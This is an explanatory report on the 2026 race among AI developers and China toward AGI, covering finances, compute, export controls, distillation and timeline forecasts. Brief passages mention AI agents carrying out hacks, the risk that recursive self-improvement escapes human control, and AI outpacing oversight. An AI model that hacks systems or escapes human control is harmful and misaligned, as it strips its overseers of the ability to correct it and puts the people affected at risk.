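- The public offering brought in $81.3 billion, from 980 million shares at $83 each.
- About 956 million of those shares came from Anthropic itself, so roughly $79 billion went to the company. The remaining $2 billion went to existing shareholders, mostly the founders.
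- A private sale of shares to other technology companies added $26 billion, for a total of about $107 billion.

Anthropic's offering was the largest on record by initial size, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX initially raised in June. SpaceX's total rose to $85.7 billion when its underwriters bought extra shares (Israel National News, *From record IPO to market surge*, 2026), and Anthropic's could rise to $93.5 billion in the same way. The $1.5 trillion valuation includes staff share options and similar promises. Without them, it was about $1.1 trillion. The shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day.

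Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Ordinary shares alone therefore don't give them enough votes to control the company. Anthropic had prepared for this by becoming a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit, and by setting up a Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and have the right to choose a majority of its board. Public shareholders who want faster growth have not yet tested this arrangement. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the means of overseeing it.

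Anthropic's strength is selling to businesses, especially through Claude Code, a tool that writes software. By the end of September, Anthropic had 11,900 customers each paying at least $100,000 a year, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025. Companies that build their work around a model pay more than people who ask a chatbot everyday questions, which helps explain how Anthropic earned more than OpenAI in the third quarter with a far less famous product.

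Anthropic's weakness is that it doesn't own enough computers. It spent nearly $9 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and another $5 billion in the third quarter. *"Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them"* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Anthropic's contract with SpaceX alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, expected in December according to the prospectus. That comes to about $37 billion a year, more than double what Anthropic spent on all its compute in the first nine months of 2026. The company can pay if its sales keep growing as they did in October, but a year of flat sales would strain its finances.

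Anthropic's newest models are Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Elbadil lists among the leading models of November and credits with first place in coding tests. The same month, an Anthropic researcher said he had used Claude to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, according to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, treats the hypothesis as proved. He reports that Anthropic has shortened the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which software can check each step.

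### Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind on August 5, 2026, to become its chair and lead Alphabet's science work (Reed, *Demis Hassabis Takes Chair Role as Google Deepmind Reshuffles*, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took over with the title of senior vice president (Deccan Chronicle, *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role*, 2026). Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI work before the 2023 merger, left to start a new venture.

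The change followed model delays and several prominent departures, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Hassabis no longer runs DeepMind day to day, but he still makes public forecasts and warnings as its chair. In October he called recent hacking by AI agents "early warning shots" and said the world would need an international regulator, according to *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (The News International, 2026).

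Kavukcuoglu sounds more like a competitor. In a Financial Times interview published on November 30, he said that "being at the frontier is priority zero" (quoted in Business Standard, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, 2026). He answers to Alphabet, where Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes through special shares. Brin has been working with the AI researchers at Google's headquarters in California, and Kavukcuoglu credits him with giving the work more focus.

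Google has more of what it needs in-house than any other developer. It designs its own AI chips, owns data centres around the world, and can put a new model into search, email and phones that billions of people already use. Its parent company, Alphabet, took in about $400 billion in 2025 and expects to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related projects. Google's AI lab, DeepMind, gets only part of this infrastructure, because the data centres also serve YouTube and outside cloud customers.

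Google fell behind earlier in the year despite its resources, which suggests that its problems were in research, organisation and keeping its best people. It recovered in the autumn by releasing four versions of Gemini 4: Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Neon came out in November and sits between Carbon, the heavy model, and Hydrogen, the light one. Kavukcuoglu said that more people used Neon each day than any other model in the Gemini app and in Antigravity, Google's coding product, but he gave no numbers. Early reactions collected by Mowshowitz were enthusiastic, and one tester said that Neon had solved problems no other model could. Mowshowitz notes that Google employees had helped spread most of this praise, but he found the rest just as favourable.

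### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg has more personal control over his company than the head of any other big publicly traded AI developer, except perhaps Musk. His special shares give him about 60% of Meta's votes, so other shareholders can't stop him from spending on superintelligence. Meta took in about $201 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from advertising, and in the spring of 2026 it planned capital spending of $125 billion to $145 billion for the year. Some of this is paying for very large data centres in Ohio and Louisiana.

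Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's effort to build superintelligence, has become one of the more worried people in the industry. On November 22 he wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people did over the next year would have great consequences. He argued that gaps in specialised knowledge, "plumbing" and experiments, rather than in intelligence, now keep models from far surpassing people. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he also found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement, and that he rejected a "handover" of society to AI.

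Wang added that Zuckerberg had called on every laboratory, including Meta's own, to devote the vast majority of its compute to serving people instead of to recursive self-improvement. This would be a meaningful restraint if companies followed it. The proposal may be sincere, but it would also suit Meta very well. Billions of people use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so Meta has an obvious use for models that serve individuals, while OpenAI has made automated research its first goal.

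Meta's current models belong to a family called Muse. The company released Muse Spark in April 2026 and Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model, in August. Wang says Meta delayed Muse for months for safety reasons. Meta's products give it enormous reach, but it rebuilt its AI effort only in 2025. It also has a smaller business selling AI to companies than OpenAI or Anthropic does, so most of any return on its spending has to come through its own apps.

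### xAI, now part of SpaceX

Musk's stated goal for xAI is to "understand the universe". SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to finanzen.at's *SpaceX’s AI Unit Brought In More Revenue Than Starlink Last Quarter* (2026). SpaceX went public in June, and by late November its market value was above $1.8 trillion.

It's no longer clear how hard SpaceX is trying to win. In August Musk temporarily renamed a chat group for hundreds of his AI engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to a New York Times report cited in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) and elsewhere. He told the group that revenue per graphics processor mattered more than test scores. People who can't pay for their processors, he wrote, either go bankrupt or become landlords. In November the president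 of the AI division, Michael Nicolls, told staff that they were falling behind Anthropic. According to *SpaceX-Aktie* (2026), an article on the German site finanzen.net, the Times saw the chat messages itself but relied on three unnamed people for Musk's other remarks to employees.

Since May 2026, SpaceX has rented computing capacity to Anthropic, Google and others because it had more than it needed. During 2025, xAI had used less than half the capacity of Colossus, its data centre in Memphis. Revenue at SpaceX's AI segment rose from $813 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $7.56 billion a year later. The segment made an operating profit of $431 million, according to UA.News' *Musk says Grok Bot costs are too high*.

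SpaceX's AI segment brings in slightly more than half of the company's revenue. The segment rents out compute, but it also includes the chatbot Grok, the social network X and Cursor, a programming tool SpaceX bought in August. Udinmwen therefore overstates the share from rent in writing that SpaceX makes more than half its money by renting out compute. SpaceX doesn't publish a separate figure for rent, but Nicolas Owens, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, thinks it brings in far more than Grok and probably will continue to.

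SpaceX is still spending heavily to compete. It spent $16.4 billion on AI infrastructure in the third quarter, more than twice the AI segment's revenue. It plans to quadruple the capacity of its data centres on the ground to 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027, according to Dagens PS's *Musks högra hand ville hålla igen*. (One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Musk also wants data centres in orbit, where solar power is plentiful and nobody has to wait for a grid connection, but none exists yet. Andrew McCalip, head of research at the space company Varda, estimates that a gigawatt in orbit would cost $51.1 billion over five years, more than three times the cost on the ground.

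SpaceX's own AI products have had mixed success. Grok Bot, an agent that browses websites and processes invoices, had 800,000 paying weekly users in early October, double the number in September, but Musk says it costs too much to run for what it earns. SpaceX has dropped its AI companions and disbanded the 60-person team behind its image and video generator. Its last Grok model of the summer, Grok 4.6, came out in August.

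Mowshowitz thinks SpaceX should probably give up and sell its compute, but the rental contracts don't commit it to leaving the race for good. Either side can cancel them on 90 days' notice, and Musk says he aims to split the computers about evenly between SpaceX's own AI products and its customers. If SpaceX found a better way to train models, it would own more of the hardware it needed than Anthropic does.

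### Microsoft and two start-ups

As OpenAI's backer, Microsoft couldn't pursue AGI independently until the two companies revised their contract in October 2025. Mustafa Suleyman announced Microsoft's superintelligence team the following month. The team has the company's money and data centres behind it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, answers to a widely held group of shareholders. Microsoft had already released MAI-1-preview, its first large text model trained from scratch, in August 2025. It can also sell OpenAI's models, and now Anthropic's, to the customers its own team is building for, which protects Microsoft if the team fails but makes the team easier to do without.

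Sutskever has run Safe Superintelligence himself since July 2025. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, although it had no revenue and no public model. Google is a shareholder and supplies much of its compute. In an interview in November 2025, Sutskever was less sure than before that the company should release nothing until it had built superintelligence, because he had come to think people needed to see powerful AI to understand it. The company doesn't have to please customers, so it can try unfashionable ideas, but outsiders can't tell whether they work.

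Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025. She says she wants to build AI that people can understand and adapt to their own needs, and she doesn't call it superintelligence. The company raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation that July, before it had a product, and in October it launched Tinker, a service for customising open-weight models. It has struggled to keep staff. One co-founder left for Meta that October, and two more returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

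### The suppliers

All these companies depend on the same few suppliers, and several of the suppliers own shares in them. The buyers in Anthropic's private placement were:

- Nvidia and AMD, which design AI chips, and Broadcom, which helps other companies design their own
- TSMC, which manufactures most advanced chips, and Micron, which makes memory
- Google and Microsoft, which rent out computers and also develop rival models

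OpenAI has similar backers. Nvidia has invested about $30 billion and the Japanese investor SoftBank about $65 billion, according to CNBC's David Faber, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*.

Critics call some of these deals circular. In November 2025, for example, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft computing that runs on Nvidia chips. Some of the suppliers' money could come back to them as sales. The suppliers do get shares in return, and this isn't fraud, but it makes demand look stronger than it would if developers paid for chips only with money from their customers. If a developer failed, its supplier would also lose both an investment and a customer.

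Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that don't sell it anything, which is reassuring on this point. OpenAI's losses are less reassuring. Investors were already nervous by November, when Jensen Huang abruptly left as Nvidia's chief executive. Markets fell so far that President Trump intervened to have him reinstated, according to Mowshowitz.

The cloud companies, which rent computers to others, have ties to more than one AI developer. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, but on December 1 it also widened its partnership with OpenAI, and it sells OpenAI's latest cybersecurity model. Microsoft owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Google held about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 and supplies it with chips, so it profits when Claude does well, even if Claude takes a customer from Google's own Gemini.

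Google is also renting computers from SpaceX, for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to a regulatory filing cited in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). The New York Times reported $800 million. Google may take less capacity for a lower fee if SpaceX delivers late, but nobody has explained why the two figures differ. If even Google needs to rent computers from a competitor, money alone evidently can't get them built fast enough.

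Selling computing capacity to a rival makes sense for the seller because AI chips lose value quickly even when idle, and the rental income helps pay for their replacements. The buyer gets capacity this year, when building its own could take several years. So a developer that falls behind can still make money by supplying the leaders, as SpaceX does, and a developer with strong models can stay ahead without owning a data centre.

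But a company that rents its computers can lose them. SpaceX's agreement with Google lets either party leave on 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026, and its agreement with Anthropic has a similar notice period. Anthropic would find it very hard to replace $3.1 billion worth of computing a month that quickly. Musk has little reason to drop a customer that pays so much, and he said in November that Anthropic wanted much more capacity, perhaps another 10 gigawatts. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this.

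## Is China racing too?

Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and Alibaba has published a roadmap to superintelligence. The Chinese government also wants China to lead in AI, but its policy documents are mostly about using AI in factories, hospitals and offices. So there is good evidence that Chinese companies are racing to build AGI, and that the US and Chinese governments compete over AI in general. There is much weaker evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence, though many people in Washington take it for granted.

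### What Chinese companies say and do

Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business as well as online shops, has the most explicit goal. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual technology conference that AGI now looked certain and would be only a beginning. He described three stages on the way to superintelligence. In the first, AI learns from what people have written. In the second, it acts on its own to assist them. In the third, which amounts to recursive self-improvement, it learns directly from the physical world and improves itself until it surpasses humans.

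Wu was also promoting Alibaba's cloud business. He predicted that the world would end up with only five or six giant cloud platforms, and he wanted customers to believe that Alibaba's would be one of them. But the company is spending a lot. It had already pledged 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. The original pledge averages about $18 billion a year, less than a tenth of what Alphabet expects to spend in 2026.

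DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made his money running a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. He told the Chinese outlet Waves in 2024 that DeepSeek's goal was AGI, so it had to develop new model designs instead of copying an existing one and rushing out products. He said money had never been his problem, but the American ban on advanced chips was. DeepSeek still seems to put research ahead of its users. In mid-November 2026 it began limiting the length of documents its chatbot would read because it was moving computing power to training, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

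The start-ups Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) both say they are pursuing AGI. Moonshot released its flagship model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 and an update, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. Both times it ran short of computing power and had to turn away subscribers or limit their use. Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University, released GLM-5.4 on November 23. It had planned to release a much larger model, GLM-5.5, that month, but has fallen behind schedule, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

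ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has many more users than either start-up. Its chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. ByteDance's research team, Seed, says it is looking for new approaches to general intelligence. Xiaomi, best known for phones and electric cars, hired a former DeepSeek researcher, Luo Fuli, to lead work on its MiMo models. She has said her goal is AGI that extends from language into the physical world.

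These ambitions are similar to those of the American developers, but except for Alibaba, the companies talk more about AGI than about superintelligence. None of them has access to nearly as much computing power as OpenAI or Google.

### What the Chinese state says and does

China's government set a national goal for AI before most Western governments did. Its 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan called for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, said that China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, promote innovation and guard against the risks. Translators usually render the phrase as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", a category that already included ChatGPT. The Politburo did not define the term or set a deadline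 or budget.

China's main AI policy today is "AI Plus", which the State Council, the country's cabinet, set out in August 2025. It promotes the use of AI in scientific research, industry, consumer products, public services, administration and international cooperation. It aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but sets no target date for AGI or superintelligence. At a Politburo study session that April, Xi Jinping had likewise called for AI development to focus on applications, and for China to become self-reliant in chips and basic software.

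Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, reads the policies this way too. He told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's national programmes focus on integrating AI into manufacturing, healthcare, science, education and government. He added that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence, so "applications" includes weapons and surveillance as well as factory robots.

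Beijing's chip policy also suggests that it expects a contest lasting decades. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful but older AI chip, and Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million for 2026. The Chinese government then indicated that it would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances (Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*). A government that expected superintelligence in two years, and thought the winner would take everything, would presumably want those chips as fast as possible. Beijing was willing to slow its own developers to protect demand for Chinese chips.

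### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Those who say Beijing is racing point to the importance it gives AI and to its efforts to get around American restrictions. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that the Communist Party sees AI as central to its competition with the United States and is using every means to strengthen its AI industry. Anthropic made a similar case in May 2026, saying that the party already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents, hack foreign governments and strengthen the army. These uses are evidence of what the party might do with AGI, but not that it is trying to build AGI first.

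The party's relationship with the companies provides somewhat better evidence. Liang was among the entrepreneurs who met Xi in February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek became famous, and he has said openly that he wants AGI. No large Chinese company can pursue a goal like that for long against the party's wishes. Beijing could also be keeping a more ambitious programme secret, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project.

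Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence that China's leaders are in an all-out race to superintelligence. He says the idea of such a race comes largely from American companies, commentators and officials. He worries that the idea could become self-fulfilling, since each side has a reason to hurry if it believes the other is hurrying.

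American leaders who describe a race are easy to find. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in Situational Awareness, a widely read 2024 essay series, that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that "the United States must win". That November a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins". Xi has said nothing comparable about superintelligence in public.

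VOA, an American state broadcaster, now uses "superintelligence" as another word for AI, which can mislead readers. This usage is the only reason its *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) calls Zhipu and Moonshot "superintelligence developers".

Another critic is the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI, he objects to Anthropic's assumption that the next two years will decide the contest. Ding notes that in January 2025 Amodei warned that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and by May 2026 the company was writing about 2028. In an earlier book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding argued that countries have gained most from past technologies such as electricity by spreading them through the economy rather than inventing them first. If AI is similar,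 AI Plus is a serious attempt to win a different competition, which is to put AI to use across the economy.

The Chinese state sees itself as competing with the United States. When Amodei proposed slowing AI development in September 2026, the party newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China and preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). This language reflects resentment at being behind and a desire to catch up, but it doesn't show that China's leaders expect superintelligence soon or think that being first would be decisive.

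A government in an all-out race might pool its scarce chips in one national project. Parrack (2026) considers this possibility in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, in a list of possible objections to an American slowdown. There is no public sign that China has pooled its chips in this way, and at least half a dozen Chinese developers still compete with one another for them. On present evidence, Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of the state is closer to the truth than CNAS's. But it would be unwise to rely on his account for long, because AI Plus requires mostly the same data centres, chip factories and researchers as a crash programme would.

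### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates put the best Chinese models between four months and a year behind the best American ones. Some of the differences are less serious than they look, because the estimates measure different things:

- Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*
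- Epoch's shorter figure of about four months compares open-weight models from any country, whose parameters anyone can download, with the best models of any kind. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but this isn't a comparison of countries.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, puts two Chinese models four to seven months behind, but only on cybersecurity tasks.
- Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American companies are "rarely more than" six to 12 months ahead, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That gives a usual maximum and not an average, although people often repeat it as if it were his estimate of the gap.

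Release dates also complicate the comparison. Epoch can date a model only from its public release, but OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their strongest models for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. A ChinaTalk article therefore adds two months to Epoch's average, raising it from seven months to nine. This is a personal estimate, and the right adjustment changes whenever a company holds back a model for longer than usual.

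The writer Dan Wang also puts the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, as did Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks. According to Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a speaker from an American AI company gave the same range at a Stanford event and said the lead might be closer to 18 months if Chinese developers stopped training on American models' outputs, a practice called distillation. American companies have an interest in both claims, because a short lead makes the competition sound urgent and blaming distillation supports their case for government help against it.

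The same lag in months is also a larger gap in ability when the leader is improving faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that were true of all the leading American developers, a six-month gap would now cover as much progress as a 12-month gap did in 2025. Chinese developers could stay the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in what their models can do.

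### Chips and export controls

The United States has a much larger lead in computing power than in models. In 2022 it began using export controls to restrict sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Estimates of the resulting gap in compute range from about seven to one (Wang) to 16 to one, with Parrack putting it at nine to one.

These estimates vary partly because Chinese developers get chips in several ways, and some of those chips are hard to count. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, the journalist Aqib Zakaria puts China's stock of its own chips at the equivalent of about one million Nvidia H100s, a model from 2022, compared with more than 30 million in the United States. Chinese companies could reach almost another million by renting computers in Southeast Asia. China also has imported Nvidia chips, some legal and some smuggled. The 16-to-one figure,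 from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compares only the leading developers and includes what the Chinese developers rent abroad.

Each further step in a model's ability takes several times more compute. Based on how ability has grown with compute in the past, the institute estimates that the 16-fold advantage should put the United States about 13 months ahead. The actual gap is roughly half that, and the institute attributes the other six and a half months to distillation.

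The estimate of distillation's effect is much less certain than its decimal place suggests, because it depends heavily on the ratio. A ratio of sixteen to one is four doublings, so 13 months works out to a little over three months per doubling. If the true ratio were seven to one, the same rule would predict a lead of about nine months, and distillation would have to account for only two or three of those months.

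Export controls would have widened the gap further if Chinese developers hadn't found ways around them. In 2023 Washington stopped the developers from ordering chips through foreign affiliates, and many began renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia, Indonesia and elsewhere instead, which was legal. A scandal at Nvidia in the autumn of 2026 drew attention to these rentals and to Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Hindustan Times cited people familiar with the situation who said Megaspeed had arranged for billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to go to China itself.

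Under a rule that took effect on November 19, overseas data centres need a US licence to rent large amounts of advanced American computing power to Chinese companies. Some that were already doing so must get permission by February 17, 2027, to continue. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The reports of these delays come from unnamed sources and are partly forecasts, but they fit what analyst Paul Triolo told VOA, that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do.

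Chinese groups have built several large clusters from smuggled hardware, including Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, but industry insiders told Hindustan Times that the clusters fall far short of what developers need for training. Some companies are now looking for data centres in the United States and Europe that they could rent through local firms with no obvious link to China. This would be risky, and they would struggle to find enough chips in one place for a big training run.

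The US chip controls affect AI Plus much less. Jia Zijian, the founder of a Chinese education company, said in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that the effect on firms building AI into their products had been minimal, because few of them train their own models and those that do don't need the most powerful chips. The controls therefore slow China mainly in the race to build the most advanced AI, which Beijing talks about less than AI Plus.

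### Distillation

Distillation narrows the gap by letting a developer copy skills instead of discovering them. The developer sends a stronger model large numbers of questions or programming tasks, often through thousands of fake accounts, and collects the answers and, if possible, the reasoning behind them. Distillation helps most in post-training, the later stages that refine a model for particular tasks, but it can't replace the huge amount of compute needed for pretraining.

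American developers have described very large campaigns to distill their models. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Chinese developers had held about 16 million exchanges with Claude. About 13 million of these came from MiniMax and mostly concerned programming. In September it attributed 151 million to Alibaba alone. It also accused Zhipu and Moonshot, among others. Moonshot says the improvements in Kimi K3 came from design changes, not distillation. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because both could have contributed.

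OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect people collecting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers get 90% to 99% less data as a result. The Business Times' sources say such safeguards helped delay GLM-5.5, which is more persuasive evidence than a company's own statistics. But Chinese users can still buy access to Claude through overseas resellers, some of whom also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Programming skills are particularly hard to protect because an AI agent's edits and commands have to be visible to the programmer using it, and a rival can learn from them without seeing the reasoning.

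Following the leaders also helps Chinese developers in less contentious ways. They can read about techniques that have already worked, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less. They also develop their own techniques, especially for getting more out of fewer chips, though American companies can copy those.

### Open release

Most leading Chinese developers release their best models as open weights. This wins them users, including in the United States, and lets other companies run the models on their own computers, which helps when the developer is short of chips. It also lets Chinese developers build on one another's work, so Moonshot can quickly adopt a good idea from DeepSeek.

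Chinese companies give up revenue by releasing their models openly, because anyone can use the models without paying. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. American developers spend their revenue on more compute and higher salaries. Open release probably helps China stay close now but leaves its companies less able to pay for larger training runs later. American developers can also study the open models, so some of the benefit goes to the companies China is trying to catch.

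### Can China make its own chips?

Export controls would lose most of their effect if Chinese factories could make enough good AI chips, but the factories are a long way from doing so. David Feith, a former US official who supports the controls, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei planned to make only about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026. It has installed many of its chips in a huge data centre in Inner Mongolia, but Epoch estimates that the centre has only about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

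Chinese chip factories depend on foreign machines, above all the lithography systems that print circuits onto silicon. China can't buy the best machines from ASML, the Dutch company that leads the market, but in 2024 and 2025 it imported about 90 advanced systems a year, nearly two-thirds of those ASML sold. Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a think tank that favours stricter controls, argues that if the imports continue, China could approach or match American chip production within a decade. According to ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*, his organisation projects that if the imports stopped now, China might be making about one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. Congress is considering a bill, the MATCH Act, that would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales and repairs.

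There is a serious argument that tighter controls will eventually help China. While its developers could rent Nvidia chips abroad, they had little reason to settle for Huawei's. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, defends the old arrangement because it drew customers away from Chinese chipmakers. Executives at Alibaba and the internet company Tencent now say they expect to depend more on domestic chips. But Beijing was already pushing its companies to use domestic chips when they could still rent abroad, and more demand won't by itself give Huawei the machines it lacks.

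DeepSeek may provide the first good test of Chinese AI chips. It has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to people familiar with the matter. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the level of the leading Western developers. Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind American ones in the near term, while China's AI industry becomes harder for Washington to cut off.

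## When do the developers say it will arrive?

The developers' answers range from "it has arrived" to about 2031, partly because the developers are predicting different things. The table therefore separates AGI (or something close to it), AI that does AI research, and superintelligence.

| Milestone | Who | When | Prediction, as they defined it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Altman | August 2026 | OpenAI will have a system that he would call AGI | End of 2026 |
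| AGI | Hassabis | October 2026 | A system with the brain's full cognitive range | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Close to AGI | Amodei | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| Close to AGI | Suleyman | February 2026 | AI fully automates most tasks people do at a computer | February to August 2027 |
| Close to AGI | Musk | August 2026 | AI matches or beats people at nearly all digital work | End of 2027 |
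| Automated research | OpenAI | October 2025, repeated September 2026 | An AI researcher that works under human supervision | March 2028 |
| Automated research | Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | AI builds its own successor with no human involved | About 30% by 2027, 60% by end of 2028 |
| Superintelligence | Altman | February 2026 | Early forms, with much of the world's intellectual capacity in data centres | End of 2028 |
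| Superintelligence | Musk | July 2026 | AI exceeds the intelligence of all humanity combined | About 2031 |
| Superintelligence | Musk | November 22, 2026 | "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" (undefined) | Now |
| Superintelligence | Wang | November 22, 2026 | "Superintelligence is arriving": models greatly surpass people in every field | None |
| Superintelligence | Zuckerberg | June 2025 | AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way is "coming into sight" | None |
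| Superintelligence | Wu, Alibaba | September 2025 | AI that learns from the physical world and improves itself beyond humans | None |

Altman's AGI date is the nearest, and it is the hardest to check because he decides what counts as AGI. According to Infobae, he told TIME that he expected Astra to be OpenAI's first model to invent new things in a way that mattered, which is close to what he means by AGI. 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang told investors the same week that the industry could say it had achieved AGI "for many tasks", which is a weaker claim than full generality.

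Amodei, Suleyman and Musk described kinds of work instead, which makes their forecasts easier to test. Amodei made his in remarks at Davos, according to Free Press Journal. Suleyman told the Financial Times that his included the tasks of lawyers, accountants and project managers. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) reports that Musk limited his to work done without handling physical objects, including coding, legal work and design.

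The two forecasts about automated research are for very different milestones. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki first gave the March 2028 date in October 2025, when he predicted systems that could do more advanced research than an intern, according to The Information. People would still supervise those systems. Anthropic co-founder Clark gave odds on full recursive self-improvement, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026). That milestone is much harder to reach, but he still thought it more likely than not within nine months of OpenAI's date.

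Altman also now expects a shorter gap between AGI and superintelligence. In December 2024 he guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", with "a long continuation" before superintelligence, according to the journalist Alex Heath. In February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that early superintelligence might be only a few years away, according to Евроком's *Сам Алтман* (2026). He asked listeners to take the forecast seriously but not to treat it as exact. If his dates for AGI and superintelligence both hold, the gap between them will be about two years.

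Zuckerberg, Wang and Wu gave no date. Wu came closest, saying that Alibaba's cloud business was preparing for data centres to use ten times as much power in 2032 as in 2022.

### How Hassabis's forecast moved

Demis Hassabis's forecasts are useful to compare because he has kept roughly the same demanding definition of AGI while changing the date. In December 2025 he told Axios that AGI could be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide. In April 2026 he called it very likely within five years, and in May he suggested 2030 or possibly sooner. In June he told an audience at Stanford's business school that it was three to five years away, give or take a year, as reported in 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). By October he was saying two to three years.

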